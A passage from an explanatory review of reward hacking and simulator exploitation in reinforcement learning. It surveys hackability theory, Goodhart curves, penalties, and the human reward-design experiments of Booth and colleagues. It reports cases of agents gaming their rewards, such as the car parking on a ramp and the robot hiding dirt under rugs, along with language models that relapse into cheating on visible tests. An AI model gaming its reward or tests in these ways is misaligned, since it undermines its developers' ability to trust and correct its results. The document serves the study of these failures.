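$$\max_{\phi}\; J_{\text{real}}\big(\theta^*(\phi)\big), \qquad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p_\phi}\big[J_m(\theta)\big]$$

Here φ describes the ranges, $m$ is one simulator drawn from them, and θ is the policy's parameters. The inner problem trains a policy in simulation, and the outer problem adjusts the ranges based on how that policy performs in reality. In the experiments, the choice of φ had a large effect on real performance. The method takes a lot of training and testing, since each set of ranges requires a new policy and new trials outside the simulator.

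Real trials can also mislead. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* warns that a policy may not move the system enough to reveal its physics, which leads to bad corrections to the simulator. For example, a car that hardly leaves its parking space reveals nothing about its brakes. The paper's method adjusts the simulator's parameter ranges using only the returns from real trials.

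There is some theoretical support for randomising the simulator. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) treats randomisation as a game in which the agent starts each run in one of many possible worlds without knowing which. If the set of worlds is finite, or varies smoothly enough, the best policy for this game does nearly as well on long runs in the real world as the best policy for that world. The total loss grows more slowly than the number of steps. If it grew with the square root, for example, it would be 10 over 100 steps and 100 over 10,000, so the loss per step would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. Intuitively, the agent can use the start of a long run to find out which world it is in. This doesn't help if the real world differs from all the simulated ones, as it does when they all contain the same bug.

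For learned models, the counterpart is an ensemble, a group of models that the designer trains separately on the same data. Their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ where data are scarce. Suppose five models predict returns of 11, 12, 12, 13 and 42 for one policy, and 14 each for another. If the designer goes by the average prediction, the first policy scores higher, 18 to 14, but it probably exploits a fault in the fifth model. If the designer goes by the lowest prediction instead, the second policy scores higher, 14 to 11.

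Such caution also steers the agent away from unfamiliar situations that are actually good. Five models can also all be wrong in the same way if their training data have the same gap. Ha and Schmidhuber note that models that estimate their own uncertainty reduce the exploitation problem somewhat but don't solve it.

### Moving from the simulator to the real world

A policy that relies on impossible physics will fail on a physical robot. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, whose author helped train a simulated cheetah that became a well-known case of simulator exploitation, describes this failure as a safeguard. The essay adds that physical systems respond far more slowly than computers, which limits what an agent can do to them. Agents that handle email or bank accounts have neither protection, because the software they act on is the real environment, and an exploit that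 works in training can work in use.

A designer without a robot can at least test in a second simulator, which is unlikely to have the same bugs. For example, when Sisask and colleagues tested their driving policy in CARLA, they saw how treating stop signs as yield signs had affected it.

Training on real hardware avoids simulated physics, but designers can still make mistaken assumptions about the surroundings. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second, and they tested every candidate on a physical board. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the circuit was a radio receiver picking up signals from nearby computers, and those signals were stable enough over the two milliseconds used for scoring.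 Bird and Layzell had assumed that any signal would come from the circuit itself.

### Telling an exploit from a discovery

Some results that look like simulator faults are sound. Lehman and colleagues describe a search that found a way for a six-legged robot to walk with no foot on the ground, by turning over and walking on its elbows. They list this among the valid solutions because the aim was to give a damaged robot as many gaits as possible. Dharna and colleagues call the same elbow walk an exploit. The two groups disagree only about what the walk was for. Krakovna and colleagues think that desirable and undesirable surprises lie on a spectrum, and that nobody has an objective way to separate them.

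Researchers can sometimes check a suspicious result completely. Babak Hodjat's evolutionary system produced programs for routing signals that seemed to have too few rules to work. Hodjat's team expected to find a bug in the scoring, so they tested a program on every possible input, and it was right every time. The program relied on the order in which the software evaluated its rules, so it would presumably fail on a system that used a different order.

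In other cases, someone has to understand a result to tell whether it comes from a bug in the simulator. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled simulated optics experiments in search of complex entanglement, a quantum link between particles. He allowed it two crystals and expected each to produce one pair of photons with three possible joint states, so he took the limit to be 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. A week later the program had found a state with 10. Krenn and his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, needed several days of discussion to work out that either crystal could produce all four photons, and that the photons could also be entangled in which crystal had produced them. The program had rediscovered a technique from an early-1990s experiment that Krenn had not known about. Several laboratories have since confirmed predictions based on the result.

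A controller can also succeed in the real world in a way its designers did not intend. When researchers used reinforcement learning to control the plasma in a fusion reactor in Switzerland, the controller kept it stable for two seconds, which the plant's physicists had not thought possible. It did so partly by using magnetic coils meant for a different purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. Martin Riedmiller, who led the work, said the physicists agreed that the strategy was new but asked the team never to use it again because they feared the machine would break. The team removed those coils from the controller's set of actions and retrained it, and the new controller managed the plasma without the strain.

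## How stronger optimisation enlarges a small error in the reward

Suppose a designer wants everyone on a highway with an on-ramp to have a short journey, and rewards the average speed of all the cars. In ordinary traffic, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. Nine cars are on the highway and a tenth, which the policy controls, is on the ramp. If the tenth car merges, the others make room and all ten drive at 25 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the other nine drive at 30 and the average is (9 × 30 + 0) / 10 = 27. Stopping therefore earns a higher reward, although the tenth car never arrives.

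Human drivers hardly ever park on a ramp, so a designer who checked this reward against recordings of human traffic would find nothing wrong. Training searches for any behaviour that raises the average speed, and a better search is more likely to find behaviour that nobody checked. Choosing policies by a proxy reward favours those that benefit from errors in the proxy, just as choosing them by simulated score favours those that benefit from errors in the simulator.

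### When two rewards disagree

Skalse and colleagues define the problem in terms of pairs of policies. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward and the true reward are hackable if some change of policy raises the return on one and lowers the return on the other. Otherwise they are unhackable, and a change that raises the proxy return can never lower the true return.

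Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean and earns a fixed amount for each.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | No choice of rooms gains on the proxy and loses on the true reward |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone beats the other two rooms by 1 to 0 on the proxy, but loses by 1 to 2 |
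| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom beat the kitchen by 2 to 1 on the proxy, but lose by 2.5 to 3 |

The proxy in the top row stops being safe if the robot may act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, it gets 1 on both, so the proxy rises and the true reward falls.

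Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens when the set contains all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose actions at random. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank every policy identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The reason is that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F_\pi(s,a)$$

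Here $F_\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. These visit counts are the coordinates of a point, and each reward is a direction in the same space. The points for all stochastic policies fill a solid region. If two rewards point in even slightly different directions, a small step from a point inside the region can reach a policy that scores higher on one reward and lower on the other. This is also true among policies that nearly maximise the proxy, because they fill a solid region too.

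Because a finite set of policies has gaps between its members, a reward can change slightly without reversing the ranking of any two policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward and any finite set with at least two policies that differ in their visit counts, there is a useful unhackable proxy whose ranking is not identical to the true one. The deterministic policies of a finite environment form such a set. If the true reward is gradually changed into one that reverses some pair of policies, a pair must become equal in value before any pair is reversed. At that point, the changed reward gives a different ranking but still does not reverse any pair.

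The theorem for stochastic policies guarantees that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. It does not guarantee that training will move from the better policy to the worse one, or that the loss will be large. Any policy that maximises the proxy (1, 1, 0) cleans both the attic and the bedroom, so its true reward is at least 2. A robot that cleans each room half the time gets only 1.5, so maximising the proxy improves on that robot even though the proxy is hackable. The definition also counts cases where the proxy undervalues an excellent policy that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Experiments are needed to find out how often training goes wrong.

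### More capable agents in four domains

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran the first systematic experiments on this question. Their agents controlled cars in traffic, set restrictions during a simulated COVID-19 epidemic, gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients, or played the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote a true reward for each domain and nine proxies in all, with three types of error:

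- misweighting, where the reward has the right terms but the wrong weights
- ontological errors, where a different quantity stands in for the intended one, such as average speed for commuting time
- errors of scope, where the reward measures the right thing over too small an area, such as speed only near the merge

They trained agents on the proxies and varied the agents' capability through neural network size, training length, how finely the agent could choose its actions, and how accurately it observed its surroundings. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned more proxy reward and less true reward. With four of those five, true reward dropped suddenly once capability passed a threshold.

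In the highway merge, one of the four, a model of human driving controlled most of the cars, and the agent adjusted its own car's acceleration using the positions and speeds of nearby cars. The proxy was average speed, and the true reward was based on average commuting time. Agents with smaller networks merged, but those with larger networks stopped on the ramp, which let the more numerous human-driven cars keep their speed. A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen cars merging normally and had no reason to expect the change.

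Pan and colleagues chose the proxies by hand, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real rewards fail. In Riverraid, larger agents did not exploit the flawed rewards.

Because performance can collapse without warning, Pan and colleagues also set a task in which a detector must decide whether an unknown policy is behaving aberrantly, given a trusted policy for comparison. Their detectors compared the probabilities that the two policies gave to each action. None was reliable in every domain, and one that worked well in one domain could do little better than guessing in another. The approach also requires a policy that is already trusted, and an unknown policy may differ from the trusted one because it is better.

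### Where improvement turns into decline

Optimising a proxy often improves true performance at first and reduces it later. Suppose a robot has four hours to clean. Tidying a room takes one hour and washing a floor takes two. True performance is the total number of rooms tidied and floors washed, but the proxy counts only the floors.

| Stage of training | Rooms tidied | Floors washed | Proxy | True performance |
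|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with two hours idle | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Idle time used up | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All tidying given up | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

While there is idle time, the robot can wash a floor without giving up anything. After that, every extra floor costs two tidied rooms.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generalise this account in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. The region of possible visit counts has flat sides, like a cut gem. Training moves roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it hits a side, then slides along that side. Each side bends the path, and after a bend the true reward may start to fall. The path turns further from the proxy's direction as training continues, so the risk grows with more optimisation. The risk is smaller if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small.

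Karwowski and colleagues trained policies to optimise proxy rewards with increasing strength in small gridworlds, randomly generated environments and tree-shaped ones. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with another randomly drawn reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 trials, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation became stronger. That count includes falls of any size, and random blends are unlikely to resemble designers' mistakes, so the result mainly shows that the effect can occur without a specially built example.

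The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. The designer supplies θ, an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If η<sub>i</sub> is the list of visit counts at stage $i$ of training, the designer stops as soon as

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert \; \lVert R_1 \rVert} < \sin\theta$$

where $\lVert R_1 \rVert$ is the length of the proxy after removing any part that adds the same amount to every policy's return, as potential-based shaping does. The left side is the cosine of the angle φ between the next step and the proxy. The true reward could lie up to θ further away, at φ + θ from the step, and the step would lower it if that sum exceeded 90°. This becomes possible exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ.

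In the robot example, rooms and floors are the two coordinates. The proxy points along the floor axis and the true reward is at an angle θ of 45° to it, so sin θ is 0.71. While the robot has idle time, the left side of the stopping condition is 1 and training continues. The next step would gain one floor and lose two rooms, which lowers the left side to 1/√5, or 0.45. This is below 0.71, so training stops with a true performance of 3.

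The robot could have scored 4 by tidying four rooms, but training it to clean floors never leads it to do that. If the proxy had been right and only floors mattered, stopping would have left the robot with one clean floor instead of two. The rule is pessimistic because it stops training as soon as any reward within the angle might fall.

In the experiments the rule prevented every decline, but it sacrificed on average about 10% of the true reward in the randomly generated environments and 44% in gridworlds with a cliff. The losses varied widely, and the median in the random environments was close to zero. The designer also has to know θ. If the real angle is larger than the value used, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is much smaller, training stops too soon. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, where these are available. Estimating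 visit counts is also resource-intensive in large environments.

Another option is to shorten the agent's horizon. Karwowski and colleagues found slightly smaller declines with lower discount factors. *MONA* (2025) proposes training an agent to optimise only its immediate step, and leaving foresight to an overseer who approves or rejects steps. This makes multi-step exploits harder to learn, but it also stops the agent from discovering good long plans that the overseer can't recognise. *MONA* points out that Move 37, a Go program's famous surprise move, was good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified.

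### Staying close to a known policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the idea that designers usually picture some normal range of behaviour, such as human driving, and choose a proxy that works within it. They therefore call a proxy *r*-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the states and actions of a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition is easier to apply than hackability because it sets a threshold and ignores harmless misrankings.

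The definition leads to a guarantee. Let $a$ be the new policy's gain over the base policy in proxy reward and $b$ its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

$$b \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(a - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The term χ² measures how far the new policy's visits depart from those of the base policy. It is the new policy's average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}} - 1$, where μ is the discounted share of a policy's visits that goes to a given state and action. If $r$ = 0.8, χ² = 1 and $a$ = 0.9, the true reward must have improved by at least (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.375. If $a$ is 0.5, the bound is negative and does not guarantee any improvement. The bound holds only if the base policy sometimes takes every action that the new policy takes, in the same states.

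Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Developers of language models commonly use a different penalty, the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of actions and grows with the logarithm of their ratio. Small changes in action can add up to very different situations, as when a policy gives slightly less insulin at each step and the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. A penalty on visits increases with this drift, while a penalty on actions may hardly change. Detectors that compare actions have the same weakness. The χ² penalty is also much larger than the KL penalty for behaviour that is rare under the base policy. Suppose a policy spends half its time stopped on a ramp. If the base policy does so 1% of the time, the KL divergence between their visits is 1.6 and √χ² is 4.9. If the base policy does so 0.01% of the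 time, the values are 3.9 and 50.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in three of the domains from 2022. In the glucose task, they swapped the proxy and true rewards, so the proxy rewarded low cost and the true reward measured health. The table gives median true returns, where higher is better.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Blood glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no further training | −2,280 | −12.3 | −72,600 |
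| Proxy alone | −57,380 | −29.6 | −599,000 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1,330 | −12.2 | −73,400 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on visits | −1,150 | −11.2 | −47,600 |
| True reward | −930 | −2.7 | −43,400 |

With the χ² penalty, the policies achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the base policy in traffic and glucose, but only 11% in the epidemic. Staying near a mediocre base policy rules out the best policies as well as the worst. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses the same set-ups, explains that the epidemic's base policy imitated a mixture of real government strategies. The results also overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers report the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which a designer normally can't measure.

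Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can also fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose a behaviour whose reward is too high by $M$ has probability $1/M^2$ under the base policy. A new policy can produce an error of 10,000 on 1% of runs and otherwise act as before. It gains 100 in average proxy reward for a KL divergence of about 0.13. With an error of 1,000,000 on 0.1% of runs, it gains 1,000 for a divergence of only 0.02. True performance hardly changes in either case, so the proxy reward can grow without limit while the policy gets no better. The square root of the χ² divergence is 100 for the first policy and 1,000 for the second, as large as their gains in proxy reward.

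If the probability of an error shrinks exponentially with its size, each unit of false reward requires roughly one unit of KL divergence, and the penalty works. Kwa and colleagues measured several reward models, networks that learn to predict human judgements, and found errors consistent with this milder case. They warn that other sources of reward may be worse.

### Preparing for the worst reward

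A designer can also admit to not knowing the true reward and train for the worst plausible one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the base policy. For a given policy they can calculate the worst of these exactly. In the notation above, training then maximises

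$$r\,a - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - a^2}$$

With the earlier numbers ($r$ = 0.8, χ² = 1, $a$ = 0.9), this gives 0.72 − 0.26 = 0.46, a stronger guarantee than 0.375 for the same policy. Across five test environments, including the epidemic and traffic tasks, the method did better than Laidlaw's against worst-case rewards and stayed competitive on the true reward. Laidlaw's method did worse partly because of its implementation. Its policies still entered situations that the base policy never reached, and the network it used to estimate visits had too little training. Training that network more helped.

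This approach also makes policies too cautious, because they guard against every correlated reward, including absurd ones. Liu and colleagues reduce this caution by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the gap between cars. That version lost much of its advantage when the true reward depended on an unseen feature. The designer must also choose $r$. Liu and colleagues searched over several values, settled on ones from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, and say that no principled method for choosing it exists.

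Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains several value estimates, collects several ratings of each action, and gives less weight to rewards where the estimates or the ratings disagree. In tests with simulated annotators, this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%. But Singha assumes that rewards are most wrong where uncertainty is highest. In the highway example, every annotator could compute the average speed correctly and agree on it, so the method would not detect that it was the wrong thing to reward. Liu and colleagues also tested an ensemble of reward models, which improved a language model's true reward only slightly.

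### What newer experiments add

Most recent experiments use language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had shown the rise and fall in these models by 2023, using a fixed reward model in place of human judges. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the true reward rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and then declined. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) finds the same curve when a grader scores answers against a written list of criteria. In one medical experiment, the score on a separate, harder test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the score on the training criteria kept climbing to 72%.

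Whether larger models decline sooner depends partly on the judge used to train them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against two kinds of AI judge. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger models did better throughout training. When the judge reasoned before its verdict, the largest model reached the highest peak but began to decline at around step 130, compared with 320 for the next largest. The length of training also matters, because comparing the models at step 100 or at step 400 could support opposite conclusions about size.

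In some experiments, greater ability made models less likely to exploit the reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied models that had begun solving problems honestly and later went back to cheating. On easier problems, the better solver of two models stayed honest while the weaker one relapsed. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update, both relapsed sooner. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which cheating began when true reward levelled off in some models and as it dropped in others. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that coding agents built on stronger models have smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests, though the gaps never disappear.

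These findings can be reconciled with the traffic result by comparing what the intended behaviour and the exploit earn. On the highway, merging always earns less than stopping, so a better optimiser is more likely to stop. A working program passes the same visible tests as one that cheats, so a model that can write a working program loses no reward by doing so. Greater skill therefore helps when the intended solution is hard to find but earns at least as much as the exploit, whereas it makes the exploit easier to reach when the exploit earns more.

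Sudden declines may also be partly predictable. *SimHack* (2026) learns from reference training runs how exploitation develops, then simulates runs with a different model size, learning rate or order of tasks. Before anyone trained these new set-ups, it predicted how the changes would shift when exploitation begins and which set-ups would start exploiting first. A designer could use it to compare the risks of planned runs, though the simulations don't reproduce every detail of real runs.

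## What a reward designer has to know, and how rewards are written in practice

A mistake in the reward can do more harm when the optimiser is more capable, so a designer needs to know a good deal about the task before training starts. Judging by the cases so far, the designer needs four kinds of knowledge.

| What the designer has to know | A case that turned on it | Who might know |
|---|---|---|
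| Which outcomes matter | Self-driving cars ran stop signs because the reward had no term for them | Traffic authorities |
| What the outcomes are worth against each other | A car could earn back the penalty for a crash in a third of a second | Insurers, passengers, regulators |
| Which states the agent can reach or revisit | A racing boat found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing | Whoever built the game |
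| What the sensors miss | A cleaning robot hid dirt under rugs | Whoever installed the sensors |

None of this is knowledge of learning algorithms, and one person rarely has all of it. A single gap is enough for a loophole.

The gaps also interact. A camera that can't see behind a cupboard does no harm if the robot can't push dirt there. So for each term in a reward, the designer has to ask whether the agent could reach a state where the measurement looks good but the outcome is bad.

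### Go, where the rules are enough

In the board game Go, the rules supply nearly everything a reward designer has to know. They define winning, which is the only outcome that counts. Each game has one result, so a program can't collect the reward twice. The program sees the whole board, and a simulator reproduces the game exactly. A designer who has just learned the rules could write the reward as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

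A reward for winning is sparse, but when a program plays against itself, even a beginner gets a signal from it, because one side wins even if both play badly. A beginner rewarded only for winning NetHack would get no signal.

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, though players learn to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth. David Silver, one of the program's developers, recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the corner patterns that people had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study.

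Suppose a strong player had suggested adding small bonuses for sound technique to AlphaGo's reward, including one for shoulder hits on the third or fourth line. The advice would have matched expert knowledge, but it would have pushed AlphaGo away from its best-known move, Move 37, which was a shoulder hit on the fifth line. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) attributes Move 37 to a reward that did not prescribe how to play. The reward only allowed the move, and AlphaGo still needed a great deal of search and practice to find it.

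Few tasks resemble Go in this respect. No rule says who has won a car journey.

### Rewarding the outcome and not the method

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning advises designers to use the reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) quotes this advice and points out that the textbook departs from it by giving one of its example agents a bonus to encourage exploration, which grows with the square root of the time since the agent last tried an action.

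The advice makes sense because experts learn which methods work by watching people, who mostly use those methods for the right purpose. An agent rewarded for a method, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, has a reason to use it even when it does harm. Rewarding a method can also limit the agent to what its designer already knows, as the bonus for orthodox shoulder hits would have done.

Sometimes people do care how an agent does something. Nobody wants a robot to scratch a patient's itch by crushing their arm, so gentleness is one of the outcomes and belongs in the reward. To decide whether a behaviour belongs there, a designer can ask whether anyone would still want it if the results were the same without it. People would still want the robot to be gentle, but they wouldn't mind if a car left the middle of its lane.

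Designers can also safely use knowledge of methods when they can guarantee that it won't change the best policy, as in potential-based shaping. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024), an expert writes rewards that speed up learning while keeping the agent's best policies among those of the original task. But the expert already knows the optimal policy and the value of every action. Most designers have only a few rules of thumb and can't tell in advance where those rules will stop working.

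### Trial and error

Designers rarely follow the textbook's advice. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They try a reward, look at the result and adjust the numbers until the agent behaves as intended. Knox and colleagues had found the same practice in every driving paper that described its reward design process.

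To see what this habit leads to, Booth and colleagues used a small world called Hungry Thirsty, adapted from earlier work by Singh, Lewis and Barto. It is a grid of four cells by four or six by six, with some internal walls. Food is in one corner and water in another. In each of 200 steps, the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. These rules govern hunger and thirst:

- The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step.
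- It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty.
- At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.
- Only drinking at the water removes thirst.

True performance is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, in this order: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither. The reward [0, 0, 1, 1], summed over all steps, therefore equals true performance. The designer knows everything about this world and has no unforeseen outcomes or unreliable sensors to deal with.

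### Rewards that work in only one setting

Booth and colleagues first tested whether a good reward stays good when the designer changes other training settings. They let each of the four numbers take one of nine values between −1 and 1, and removed rewards that obviously favour standing at the water. That left 5,196 reward functions. (The filter they describe would leave 3,996, so some detail must be missing.) They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward and ranked the rewards by the true performance that the agents accumulated over training. They then ranked the rewards again after changing the discount factor or the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates.

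The study compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which, ignoring ties, is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The study also compared four learning algorithms, using 107 rewards that people had written for the task.

| What changed | Rewards ranked | Kendall's τ |
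|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Algorithm, the four other pairs | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

A τ of 0.07 means that two rewards keep their order in 53.5% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] is an extreme case. In 1,000 further trials, agents trained with it avoided hunger on about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps at γ = 0.8, and on about 13,000 at γ = 0.99.

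Changing the discount factor can alter which policy is best under a given reward, as it did for the pit in Jueng's grid, so some reshuffling is expected. The learning rate changes only how the agent learns, yet τ was just 0.11. Noise probably accounts for part of the disagreement, because ten agents per reward is few. Booth and colleagues found one reward that scored 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. When they repeated the comparison 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was real but smaller, as one would expect after picking the most extreme case.

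They call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. A designer who adjusts a reward until one algorithm does well may have produced a reward that suits only that algorithm. If researchers then use that reward to compare the algorithm with another, the other may do worse only because the reward wasn't tuned for it.

### Thirty people and four numbers

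Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts from four US research universities to solve Hungry Thirsty in a one-hour session. Anyone who had passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth counted as an expert. Most participants were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each chose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents and submitted the best combination. They earned $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 struggled with the larger grid, so the other 18 got the smaller one.

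The researchers judged each submitted reward by computing the best policy under it and checking whether that policy avoided hunger as well as the best policy for the true task. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53% of the participants wrote a reward that fails to encode the task in at least one layout. The test is strict, because participants trained on randomly chosen layouts and might not have seen the hardest one. But they were asked to write a reward that works in every layout, and they had only four numbers to choose.

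The researchers could check for overfitting in the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout. For 15 of them (68%), a reward they had tried and abandoned did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, and submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. The 68% is harder to interpret than the 53% because the test ignores the algorithm the participant chose and counts a loss on any one of the three algorithms. A participant could therefore fail it through a poor choice of reward or bad luck.

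All the available algorithms could learn from the reward [0, 0, 1, 1], but 97% of participants still added shaping. Participants tried about four different rewards on average.

### Why the agent drinks for ever

One participant, P25, explained the choice of rewards aloud. P25 considered being neither hungry nor thirsty the best state and gave it 1, and considered being both the worst and gave it −1. P25 also thought it better to be free of thirst than free of hunger, so being only hungry got 0.3 and being only thirsty got −0.35. The best policy under this reward function is to stand at the water and drink forever.

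Each of the four ratings sounds reasonable. To see what goes wrong, suppose that food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the small grid, and that an agent which keeps drinking never gets thirsty. It then earns 0.3 at every step. If it sets out for the food and is lucky enough to arrive without getting thirsty, it earns 0.3 on each of nine steps. It then eats ten times on average. The first nine meals pay 1 each, but it becomes thirsty during the tenth, which pays −0.35. It walks back for nine steps, hungry and thirsty, at −1 each, and drinks for 0.3. The total is

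$$9(0.3) + 9(1.0) - 0.35 + 9(-1.0) + 0.3 = 2.65$$

The trip takes 29 steps, and the agent would have earned 8.7 by drinking through all of them. Most trips are worse, because thirst usually strikes on the way and the agent has to turn back without eating. If the food is $D$ steps away, the chance of getting there first is $q = 0.9^D$. Averaged over successful and failed trips, and without discounting, an agent that keeps trying earns

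$$\frac{16.95\,q - 8}{21 - 10\,q}$$

per step.

| Distance to food | Chance of arriving before thirst | P25's reward per step, going for food | P25's reward per step, drinking for ever | Share of steps without hunger, going for food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 73% | 0.32 | 0.30 | 53% |
| 9 steps | 39% | −0.08 | 0.30 | 23% |

At three steps, going for food narrowly wins. At nine it loses badly, although it is the only way to eat at all. (If thirst could also strike while the agent drinks, drinking would still earn at least 0.17.)

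Changing the reward for hunger without thirst from 0.3 to 0 isn't enough to fix the problem. Going for food would then average −0.20 and drinking 0, because the agent risks long walks at −1 per step. With the other numbers unchanged, the designer would have to lower the 0.3 to below about −0.32 before going for food became the better choice. In a version of the task without a time limit, Singh, Lewis and Barto found by search that [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5] worked best. These rewards rate being thirsty and not hungry above having neither problem, which no sensible person would do if asked to rate the states one at a time. But they make eating worthwhile and give a slightly negative reward for drinking forever.

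Most participants (83%) rated states roughly as P25 did. Only 30% mentioned rewards accumulating or how often the agent would visit a state. One of them, P23, said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of searching for food. P23's own reward function still gave 0.5 for that state, and it fails when food and water are in opposite corners.

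The participants knew every rule of this world, and most of them still wrote an invalid reward. Knowledge of the domain is necessary, but a designer also has to work out what the rewards add up to over a whole run. Rating single moments is a natural way to judge behaviour, and Knox and Stone had earlier found that untrained people do the same when they reward an agent by hand. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from one artificial task, and their participants had about an hour. Their main practical suggestion is to define the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help a particular algorithm learn. The designer can then tune the second version freely and judge the result by the first.

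### How a language model writes a reward

If designers mostly search by trial and error, a computer can do the searching. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had the language model GPT-4 write rewards for simulated robots. Their method works as follows:

1. The model receives a description of the task in words and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the available variables, such as the positions of the fingertips. It gets no example rewards.
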